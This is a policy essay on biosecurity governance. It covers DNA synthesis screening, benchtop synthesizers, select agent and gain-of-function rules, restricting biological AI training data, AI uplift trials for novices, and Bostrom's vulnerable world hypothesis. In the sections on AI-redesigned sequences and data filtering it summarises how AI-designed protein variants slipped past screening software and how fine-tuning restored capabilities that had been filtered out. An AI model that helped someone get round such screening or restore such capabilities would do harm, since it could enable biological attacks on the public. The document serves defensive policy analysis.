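Compulsory screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and executives of American DNA suppliers in signing an open letter calling for it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The foundation helped to organise the letter. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to sign, because a law would impose the same cost on their competitors. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can absorb that cost more easily than small ones and might shape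 the rules to their advantage.

California already has such a law. *AB 1864* (GovBuddy, 2026) covers suppliers outside the state who deliver to customers in it, and makes most of the 2024 federal framework's recommendations mandatory. But the law recognises only the 2024 version of the framework, which the White House replaced five weeks after the governor signed the law. Suppliers will therefore have to meet two standards until California's legislature changes the law. The law also relies on suppliers' own public declarations, which the federal government has just stopped trusting. Only the attorney general can sue, and the law creates no programme of inspections or test orders.

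The EU proposal would make member states audit suppliers, concentrating on the riskiest. Its maximum fine would exceed the one in S.3741 for any company with annual revenue above about $15 million. A bill in New Zealand has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has more suppliers than any other country but no national screening policy. However, large Chinese companies such as BGI belong to the industry consortium and say they follow its rules.

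An economic analysis cited by IFP found that compulsory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year. This implies a cost of about £60 million a year and a benefit of £210 million. The benefit depends on how likely an engineered pandemic is and how much of that risk screening removes. Nobody can measure either, so the ratio is best read to mean that screening is worthwhile even if it only slightly reduces the chance of a very large loss.

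### Tests of the suppliers

In the best-known public test, in 2023, researchers in Esvelt's group at MIT ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval. Thirty-six shipped the order, so most suppliers either failed to recognise what they were selling or did not think it worth stopping. Suppliers may lawfully sell many such fragments, and these were not infectious, so the test did not show that a stranger could buy a working virus.

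IFP also cites a 2025 study suggesting that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. It acknowledges that specialists hotly debated the study's methods, but says several unpublished tests broadly support the conclusion. Some suppliers that claimed to screen did it badly. IFP took part in one of the unpublished tests and reviewed evidence from two more. The testers kept the results private so that nobody could use them to find a careless supplier. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't judge how bad the problem is or whether it has improved since 2024.

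Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent of them to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) repeated these targets in November in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They also want attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

The biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande helped IFP's authors to model how much protection partial coverage gives. A simpler version shows the logic. Suppose a buyer picks suppliers at random, a share c of suppliers screen, and screening catches a dangerous order with probability e. The chance that one order gets through is:

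**p = 1 − c × e**

After each refusal, the police catch the buyer or the buyer gives up with probability q. Otherwise the buyer tries again. The chance of eventually succeeding is:

**S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))**

If screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders and half of all refusals end the attempt, the results are these:

| Suppliers that screen | One order gets through | The buyer eventually succeeds |
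|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 82 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 55 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 28 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 10 per cent | 18 per cent |

Partial coverage helps, as IFP says, but each additional supplier helps more than the one before, so the last fifth of suppliers would provide nearly as much protection as the step from 50 to 80 per cent. IFP's fuller model includes people who don't order at all because they might be discovered, which would lower every figure in the last column. Reporting suspicious orders matters as much as refusing them, because if refusals never had consequences, q would be zero and a persistent buyer would eventually succeed at any level of coverage in the table.

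IFP supports its case with LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars those were. People ordering DNA for an attack may be harder to deter. A gang that steals 100 cars has about an 87 per cent chance of taking at least one with a transmitter, whereas an attacker may need only a few successful purchases.

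The model also assumes that the buyer cannot identify suppliers that don't screen. IFP therefore warns against publishing lists of suppliers that do. The November policy requires such a list, and California makes suppliers post their declarations online. Honest researchers need to know where they may buy, so the government can hardly keep the list secret. A law covering every American supplier would largely remove the conflict, because buyers could no longer use the list to find American companies that may lawfully sell without screening.

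### Sequences redesigned by AI

Most screening software checks orders for similarity to a list of known sequences. This works because evolution tends to keep related genes similar. AI design tools can now propose a protein that differs greatly from a natural one but may have the same function, and the DNA that encodes it may not resemble any sequence on the list.

Wittmann and colleagues, including researchers at Microsoft, tested whether screening software could detect proteins of concern that had been redesigned with AI (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Science, October 2025). They used open-source AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 such proteins on a computer, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. Detection was unreliable, and the weakest program missed most of the variants. The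 researchers told the developers before publishing, and after the developers updated their software, the programs caught an average of about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their function.

This was a test of software, and nobody made the redesigned toxins. IFP adds that when researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. So not all of the 3 per cent that still got through would have worked. But the design tools dated from about 2023, and newer ones are better. Scientists have since used the AI model Evo 2 to design working viruses that infect bacteria, some different enough from known viruses to count as new species.

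CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that screening against lists will probably miss AI-generated agents over time. The alternative is to predict what a sequence would do, whether or not it resembles anything known. Fourth Eon Bio, which Sentinel Bio funds, is developing software for this. S.3741 would have NIST research such methods but would not require suppliers to use them. NTI wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences, which would at least show when list-based screening begins to miss them.

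IFP thinks coverage is the more urgent problem, since nobody needs AI to get past a supplier that doesn't screen orders. That seems right for now. The 2025 study shows that developers can fix their screening software quickly once someone warns them, but the fix works only at suppliers that use the software and install the update.

### Benchtop synthesizers

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. If these machines become good and cheap enough, laboratories will no longer have to order DNA from one of a few hundred companies, and the chokepoint will weaken.

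Benchtop synthesizers were not close to this at the end of 2024. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) found that machines on sale could make at most about 120 bases at a time. DNA Script's SYNTAX, which could reach that length, cost $292,000, not including the chemicals it uses. At typical prices, that money would buy about 1,400 to 4,200 gene-length orders.

Length is hard to increase because the machine adds one base at a time and sometimes fails. If each addition works 99.5 per cent of the time, about 55 per cent of strands reach 120 bases, but fewer than 1 per cent reach 1,000. Better chemistry and automatic error correction could change this. IFP worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus on the following estimates, whose ranges cover the middle half of the forecast:

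| Question | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| When will a machine make 5,000 base pairs? | September 2028 | August 2027 to May 2030 |
| When will a machine make 10,000 base pairs? | July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2033 |
| What will the cheapest 5,000-base-pair machine cost in 2030? | $190,000 | $112,000 to $298,000 |
| How many machines able to make 1,000 base pairs will makers have sold by 2030? | 92 | 17 to 297 |
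| How many able to make 5,000? | 54 | 11 to 172 |

The forecasters expected the technology to arrive well before it became common. Existing suppliers charge low prices for thin profits, and can adopt many of the same improvements in their own factories. If the forecasts are right, supply will stay concentrated until at least 2030, but a few dozen laboratories will be able to make long sequences themselves. The forecasts are two years old and predate much of the recent progress in AI, so the technology may arrive and spread sooner than they predict.

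Regulators have an opportunity while there are few DNA machines, because they could put locks on the first hundred but not on every machine after makers have sold 10,000. Under the November policy, federally funded laboratories may buy new machines only if the machines refuse any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised. This resembles the remote permissions that engineers have proposed for AI chips, but it is further along, because SecureDNA already runs on some benchtop machines.

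Some laboratories keep their machines off the internet to protect secrets. IFP describes a way to screen sequences without connecting these machines. A researcher sends the sequence to a screening server from another computer, receives a digital certificate permitting that sequence, and carries it to the machine on a small hardware device. The authorities still have a record. Without any outside check, a machine could block an order but could not alert anyone to repeated attempts. The new policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

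A lock also has to resist tampering, so IFP proposed security certification, with standard tests of a machine's hardware and software before sale. NIST approval could provide some of this, depending on how thorough the tests are.

Controlling sales of reagents, the chemicals that a synthesizer consumes, could extend oversight to machines already in use. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework called for makers to sell their proprietary reagents only to legitimate users, and this applied even to customers they had never checked when selling the machine. Makers were also supposed to track machines that changed hands. Reagent sales give a maker some power over an old machine, as long as the machine needs chemicals that only the maker sells.

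Gronvall is right that the November policy leaves a gap here. It covers newly sold machines but only encourages makers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for old ones. The gap is small for now because the old machines make only short pieces of DNA, but it would grow if better methods of joining those pieces became common.

Export controls cover some of the more capable synthesizers. The United States and the Australia Group, 43 countries that coordinate controls on chemical and biological goods, list those designed to make more than 1,500 bases. A maker may need a licence to export one but not to sell it at home. IFP reports that companies have already broken export rules on benchtop devices, and doubts that the group's members apply the rules consistently.

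S.3741 would make sellers of benchtop DNA synthesizers check their customers. The Counterfactual argues that the bill would still let buyers make anything once they owned a machine, although one of its readers thought the wording might already require built-in screening. Congress could easily clarify this before voting. In June 2026, IFP knew of nobody in the world working full-time on the security of benchtop synthesizers.

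### The six tests for synthetic DNA

| Test | Gene-length DNA by post | Benchtop synthesizers |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | The supplier sees every order, but the authorities see only what it reports | They can trace a sale, but see what the machine makes only if it needs permission |
| Can its holders withhold it? | Yes, until the first shipment | Yes before the sale; afterwards only through locks or reagents |
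| Can an authority count it? | It can count orders, but the danger depends on the sequence | Yes, while there are so few capable machines |
| Do few parties supply it? | About 200 companies, mostly in three jurisdictions | Yes, for now |
| Does it lack substitutes? | Partly, since an attacker might alter existing DNA or obtain a live pathogen | No, since ordering by post is still easier |
| Can controls spare ordinary uses? | Yes, if checks are quick and cheap | Mostly, if secure laboratories can work offline |

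Synthetic DNA does better than AI chips on the last test, because a supplier can read each order and approve almost all of them, whereas a chip seller learns little about what the buyer will compute. Counting is less useful for DNA than for plutonium, because any competent biology laboratory can copy a small sample into as much as it wants. No equivalent of the 8 kg threshold makes sense, so the supplier has to recognise dangerous DNA the first time a customer orders it. Even perfect recognition would not stop someone who already had the pathogen, which is why governments also license the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

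## Licences for pathogens, laboratories and experiments

A government that wants to license biological research can attach the rule to stocks of a pathogen, to the laboratories that work with them, to particular experiments, or to the resulting data. The main American rules differ in whom they bind:

| What the rule covers | Main American rule | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks of listed pathogens and toxins | Select agent regulations | Anyone who holds them |
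| Laboratory safety in genetic engineering | Guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Institutions with NIH support |
| Experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous | Policy of July 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
| Data for training biological AI models | No general rule | Nobody |

Only the select agent regulations are a licence in the full sense. The NIH guidelines and the July policy are conditions of funding, so a laboratory can avoid them by not taking the money.

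### The select agent rules

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin that US law allows only registered laboratories and cleared people to hold. Select agents include the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and plague, and the toxin ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the select agent programme together.

To register, a laboratory must describe its building and planned work, and name the agents it wants and everyone who will have access to them. The FBI checks each person's records, and the approval lasts three years. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate. A registered laboratory needs permission for every transfer and must report any theft, loss or release immediately. The programme can suspend or revoke the registration.

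The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 has the latest full figures:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| People cleared for access | 8,902 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Transfers approved | 231 |
| Thefts reported | 0 |
| Losses reported | 9 |
| Releases reported | 273 |

The Federal Select Agent Program reported that it issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025 and that each took 19 working days on average.

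The term "release" covers any exposure of a worker, and none of the 273 releases made anyone ill. The programme says that work in registered laboratories has killed no laboratory worker since 2003 and caused no reported illness among the public. That is a good record, but it is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If the chance of a serious outbreak were 13 per cent a year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 22 years.

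The FBI's checks rule out very few people. In 2024 the FBI identified 18 people as legally barred, most often because of their immigration status, while the programme granted 4,210 approvals. Some people who would fail presumably never apply. The programme can also be slow. One laboratory approved in 2024 had applied in 2019.

A more basic limitation is that the rules rely on a list of named pathogens. The list in force at the end of 2024 included the first SARS virus and certain hybrids of it with SARS-CoV-2, which causes Covid-19, but not SARS-CoV-2 itself. A newly discovered or newly made pathogen is unregulated until officials add it to the list, unless it is close enough to a listed one.

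### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked for years on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. The National Research Council found in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask in Ivins's charge, but that the science alone could not prove their origin.

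At the time, laboratories had to register if they shipped or received select agents, but not if they only held them. Congress closed that gap in 2002 and added the background checks. If the FBI was right about Ivins, it is not clear that either change would have stopped him. His laboratory would have qualified for registration, he had a legitimate reason to handle anthrax, and a few grams of powder were enough for the attack.

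The government later set stricter rules for the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1. In 2024, 119 organisations held Tier 1 registrations. Laboratories must now assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access to these agents, and keep assessing them afterwards. These assessments address the risk from insiders more directly than a records check does, but they depend on colleagues noticing and reporting worrying behaviour.

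Registration would have helped the investigators more than it would have hindered the attacker. The FBI had to work out which laboratories held the strain and then collect more than 1,000 samples of it. Today the FBI could start with a national database of laboratories, agents and people.

### From Asilomar to gain-of-function research

Rules about experiments began with scientists. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some kinds of genetic engineering, and at Asilomar the following year they agreed to match containment to the estimated risk. The NIH turned this principle into guidelines in 1976. Institutions with NIH support must still follow them as a condition of their grants, and many companies do so voluntarily.

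NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards, not only genetic engineering, while cutting paperwork for low-risk work. An institution would have to submit a written assurance that it will comply, according to an NIH summary of the changes (2026). The agency would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years. An approved assurance would be close to a licence, but only institutions that the NIH supports would need one.

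Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property, and the disputed kind makes a pathogen more dangerous or transmissible. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US federal advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and the papers appeared in 2012. Supporters said the work could help prevent a pandemic by showing which changes in wild viruses to watch for, but critics said an accident could start one.

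The US government has changed its policy repeatedly since then. It began reviewing such research in 2012, stopped funding some of it in 2014, and replaced that pause with case-by-case review in 2017. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy.

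The replacement took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

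Researchers whose work might produce one of these outcomes, without a substantial risk of it, can still apply for federal money:

1. The lead scientist and a committee at the institution assess the risks and benefits, and plan how to change the experiments so that they avoid a banned outcome. A plan for doing the banned work safely doesn't qualify.
2. A new independent body reviews the proposal, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency.
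3. If the agency funds the work, the institution's committee reviews it at least once a year. If it begins to meet the definition of banned research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work raises no such concern. Violators face the same loss of funding as under the synthetic DNA policy. Award recipients must accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its loss.

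Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too strict or too vague. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of such research, as saying that the policy could prove too lax or too severe in practice. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins says it is intended to chill all research on infectious disease. The 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Other specialists say in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

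The vagueness comes partly from a sensible decision to stop relying on lists. A rule based on outcomes can cover a pathogen that nobody has named yet, but scientists often can't predict an outcome before they do the experiment. Ordinary laboratory work can change which hosts a virus infects, so whether the policy covers an experiment depends mostly on whether the result could have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as a "substantially negative outcome" in areas such as public health or the economy, which does little to settle a borderline case. Guidance from the funding agencies could help, but the policy is inconsistent about when it is due. One passage gives the agencies 120 days and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027.

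### Privately funded experiments

The policy acknowledges in its first footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would require a new statute. A university that receives federal life sciences money must report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year, but the policy only encourages it to stop that work. A company with no federal money does not even have to report, though staying outside the system may count against it if it later applies for funding.

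The select agent rules cover part of this gap. They require approval, whoever funds the work, for certain experiments on listed agents, such as making one resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. But federal law does not require a privately funded company to seek permission before making an unlisted virus more transmissible for a peaceful purpose.

Other governments have avoided this gap. In Britain, anyone who wants to do higher-risk work with genetically modified microbes needs the safety regulator's consent, regardless of who funds the work. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required permits for genetic engineering since the 1970s, including from companies. The permits did not drive the industry away, as the city has one of the world's largest concentrations of biotechnology firms.

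### Organisms that multiply

Inspectors can check a plutonium stock by comparing the amount present with the amount recorded, because plutonium does not reproduce. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes can have about a million descendants after ten hours. A thief could therefore take a trace of a culture too small to see, leave the stock looking complete, and grow as much as he wanted elsewhere. The select agent database records which strains a laboratory holds and who has access to them, because a count of the organisms would be out of date by the next morning.

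Even the records of vials can be wrong. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom on the NIH campus in Maryland found six vials of smallpox from the 1950s. By international agreement, only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, were supposed to have any.

Most of the agents on the list can also be obtained from nature. In 2024 laboratories notified the programme 1,484 times that they had identified one, in many cases after testing samples from patients or animals. It is also hard to recognise a weapons programme by its equipment, because vaccine makers, food companies and hospitals use the same fermenters, incubators and freezers.

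These difficulties help explain why the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate like the IAEA. The convention prohibits biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a violation depends largely on purpose. An inspector would expect to find anthrax in a vaccine laboratory, for example. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

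Members spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would miss cheating while exposing military and commercial secrets. The case of Iraq suggests that inspections can detect cheating. In the 1990s UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used, and in 1995 the government admitted to an offensive programme. But those inspectors had exceptional powers after a war, and they were looking for industrial-scale production, so the same method would not find a small group with one fermenter.

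### Restricting data for biological AI

The U.S. government's July policy does not ban purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity on a list of concern is involved. To limit what biological AI models can do, developers and researchers have proposed leaving hazardous data out of training or having data holders restrict access to it.

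Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. In 2025 its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data, so the model was poor at predicting how mutations would affect human viruses. Other researchers later restored some of this ability by training the model further on the kind of data its developers had excluded.

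*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the same approach on language models. The researchers filtered out text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on tests of that subject and about as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering gives less protection when a model can search the internet.

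This resistance is impressive compared with earlier safeguards, which a little further training often removes, but training on 300 million tokens doesn't take much computation. The formula 6ND gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than nine hours on a single H100 at 40 per cent efficiency. A determined user would have more trouble finding suitable data than paying for the chip, which is a reason to control the data as well.

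In February 2026, researchers writing in Science proposed controlling access to biological data through "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Nearly all the data would remain open. The controls would apply mainly to new measurements that link a pathogen's genes to properties such as how easily it spreads.

The proposal is most promising for data that nobody has published yet. Few laboratories can make such measurements, many of them depend on public funding, and a funder could require secure storage from the start. Data already online is as hard to withdraw as PGP was. Restrictions would slow vaccine designers who need the same measurements, so an access system would have to approve their requests quickly.

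Withholding a finished model may also become less effective. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. AISI expects agents to get better at this, which could undermine safeguards that rely on keeping a tool private.

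### Is skill a barrier?

Many specialists think that a lack of practical skill stops more would-be attackers than any licence. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which is learned through practice and hard to write down, such as recognising when a culture looks unhealthy. The standard example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, laboratories and trained scientists but failed in its attempts to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s. It failed partly because its anthrax came from a harmless vaccine strain, so control over dangerous strains may also have mattered.

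If AI can supply the missing skill, governments will have to rely more on their other controls. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to the evaluation organisation METR (2026). These questions did not test what a beginner could do in a laboratory with the model's help, and researchers have since tried to measure that directly.

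*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment, the trial of 153 novices that Sentinel Bio helped fund. About half, chosen at random, had access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had the internet alone. All worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which 69 per cent of the AI group managed, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

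So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of about three quarters in the completion rate to an increase of more than two and a half times. The researchers would have needed about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent. Earlier laboratory trials were far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a 2026 comparison of such studies, lists one with eight participants and another with ten.

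A new analysis of the same trial weakens the case that hands-on skill was the obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, the original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded. They found that only 29 had used the right materials and method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41 per cent instead of 21 per cent. The 29 may have been the more capable participants, so an average novice with correct advice might do worse. Still, the models of mid-2025 gave a lot of wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

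AI helps much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes evidence that current frontier models can give accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, though this does not show whether a novice could follow it.

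Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that governments should not rely on attackers' inexperience for protection, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Experts can underestimate how hard routine laboratory work is for beginners, and the low completion rates in both groups of the trial suggest that it is hard. But an attacker could have more than eight weeks, and might already have some training.

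No large published laboratory trial has tested the models of late 2026. The AI company Reflection compared its Beam model with the older Kimi K3 before release, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning exercise with no laboratory work and no statistically significant result. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Until somebody publishes a large trial, the evidence supports treating skill as a real barrier that is probably getting lower, at an unknown speed.

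Automation may lower it in a different way. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments on DNA. People still prepare its chemicals and deal with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations did not show that a novice could do dangerous work there. If such laboratories start selling their services, licensing them could also be useful, because the operator would see each request before the machines carried it out, much as a DNA supplier sees each order.

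### The six tests for biological research

| Test | Listed pathogens | Dangerous experiments | Hazardous data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | Rarely, without entering the laboratory | Mostly from grant applications and publications | Not once people hold private copies |
| Can its holders withhold it? | Yes for laboratory stocks, but not for pathogens in nature | A funder can refuse money, but others may pay | Only before publication |
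| Can an authority count it? | It can count laboratories and people, but not organisms | It can count proposals | It can count datasets, but not copies |
| Do few parties supply it? | Yes for smallpox, no for most others | No, many laboratories have the equipment | Yes for some new measurements |
| Does it lack substitutes? | No, since an attacker might use an unlisted pathogen or synthetic DNA | Partly, since computer models may replace some experiments | Uncertain, since developers may find other data |
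| Can controls spare ordinary uses? | Mostly, because few scientists need these agents | With difficulty, because vaccine research can look much the same | Mostly, if they cover only a small part of the data |

Pathogens are harder to count than anything else governments try to license, except files. The select agent programme works as well as it does because it counts 230 organisations and 8,902 people instead. They have careers and reputations to lose, and inspectors know where to find them. The inspectors have no reason to visit someone who grows a pathogen from a soil sample in a rented room, because that person has never applied to the programme.

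## Governing dangerous technology without a chokepoint

Someone growing a pathogen in a rented room has no licence for a regulator to revoke, but still needs the right organism and some skill. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a harder case, in which making a weapon of mass destruction requires nothing scarce.

### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

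Bostrom imagines a world in which people can make nuclear weapons from common materials such as glass and batteries. A government could ban nuclear physics, but physicists would wonder why, and some would work out the reason. Scientists abroad would discover the method independently. The government could instead confiscate glass and batteries, but it could never find them all. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, extortionists, nihilists and people who are merely curious destroy many cities, while governments resort to informants, constant digital monitoring and summary executions. In the pessimistic scenario, society breaks up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

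His vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this case. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

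1. **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States lack surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it "virtually impossible" for individuals or small groups to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population very strongly opposes.
2. **Limited capacity for global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems and protect global commons, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
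3. **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and a few hundred of them could devastate civilisation if nuclear weapons were easy to make. Punishment would not deter them, and nobody could keep the method secret or remove the materials. The police would therefore have to notice each attempt and stop it in time. If the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions, one country with weak policing would endanger all the others, so a global authority would have to make every country police the threat adequately.

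Making people less destructive would help little. Bostrom suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction if they could, might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers a disaster would take, and halving the group prevents a disaster only if that number lies between the group's new size and its old one. If the plausible numbers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance of this is about 10 per cent across three powers of ten and 5 per cent across six.

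Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim it is true. He treats it as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to weigh against the reasons on the other side. He would start with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories. He would also rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA than let anyone buy a synthesizer. This arrangement would preserve a chokepoint that still exists.

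### Disputed premises

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour, where a black ball destroys the civilisation that draws it. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that engineers develop technologies in steps that others can trace. He wants researchers to map these steps so governments can identify dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. Bostrom partly agrees, since he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. But a good map would also help attackers find the dangerous branches. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, worries that naming a dangerous technology can be almost enough to bring it into existence, and thinks early warnings about AI inspired several founders of today's leading AI companies.

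Ćirković also denies that the apocalyptic residual has a fixed size. He thinks totalitarian rule radicalises people, so a global police state might create more of the attackers it was supposed to stop. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is not much evidence. But if Ćirković is right, Bostrom's argument would be weaker.

The premise that prevention is the only adequate defence is also disputed. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a competition essay, argues that each dangerous technology almost certainly has an antidote, as cheap vaccines might be for engineered viruses. Faster progress in many fields would then shorten the dangerous period between the weapon and the antidote. In the essay's online discussion, a reader pointed out that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker may need to use a weapon only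 once, whereas defenders may need the antidote everywhere. The author replied that an antidote counts only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the weapon when both arrive together. That definition answers the objection but gives no reason to expect such antidotes to exist.

### Surveillance and liberty

Bostrom illustrates the policing he has in mind with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that at about $140 a person each year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

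Even a very accurate system would flag many innocent people. Suppose that one person in a million is planning an attack, and the system catches all of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. Among 8 billion people, it would flag 8,000 plotters and about 8 million others, or 1,000 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom thinks the public might support locking up 100 innocent people per plotter after attackers had destroyed a few great cities. Even to reach that ratio, the system could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000.

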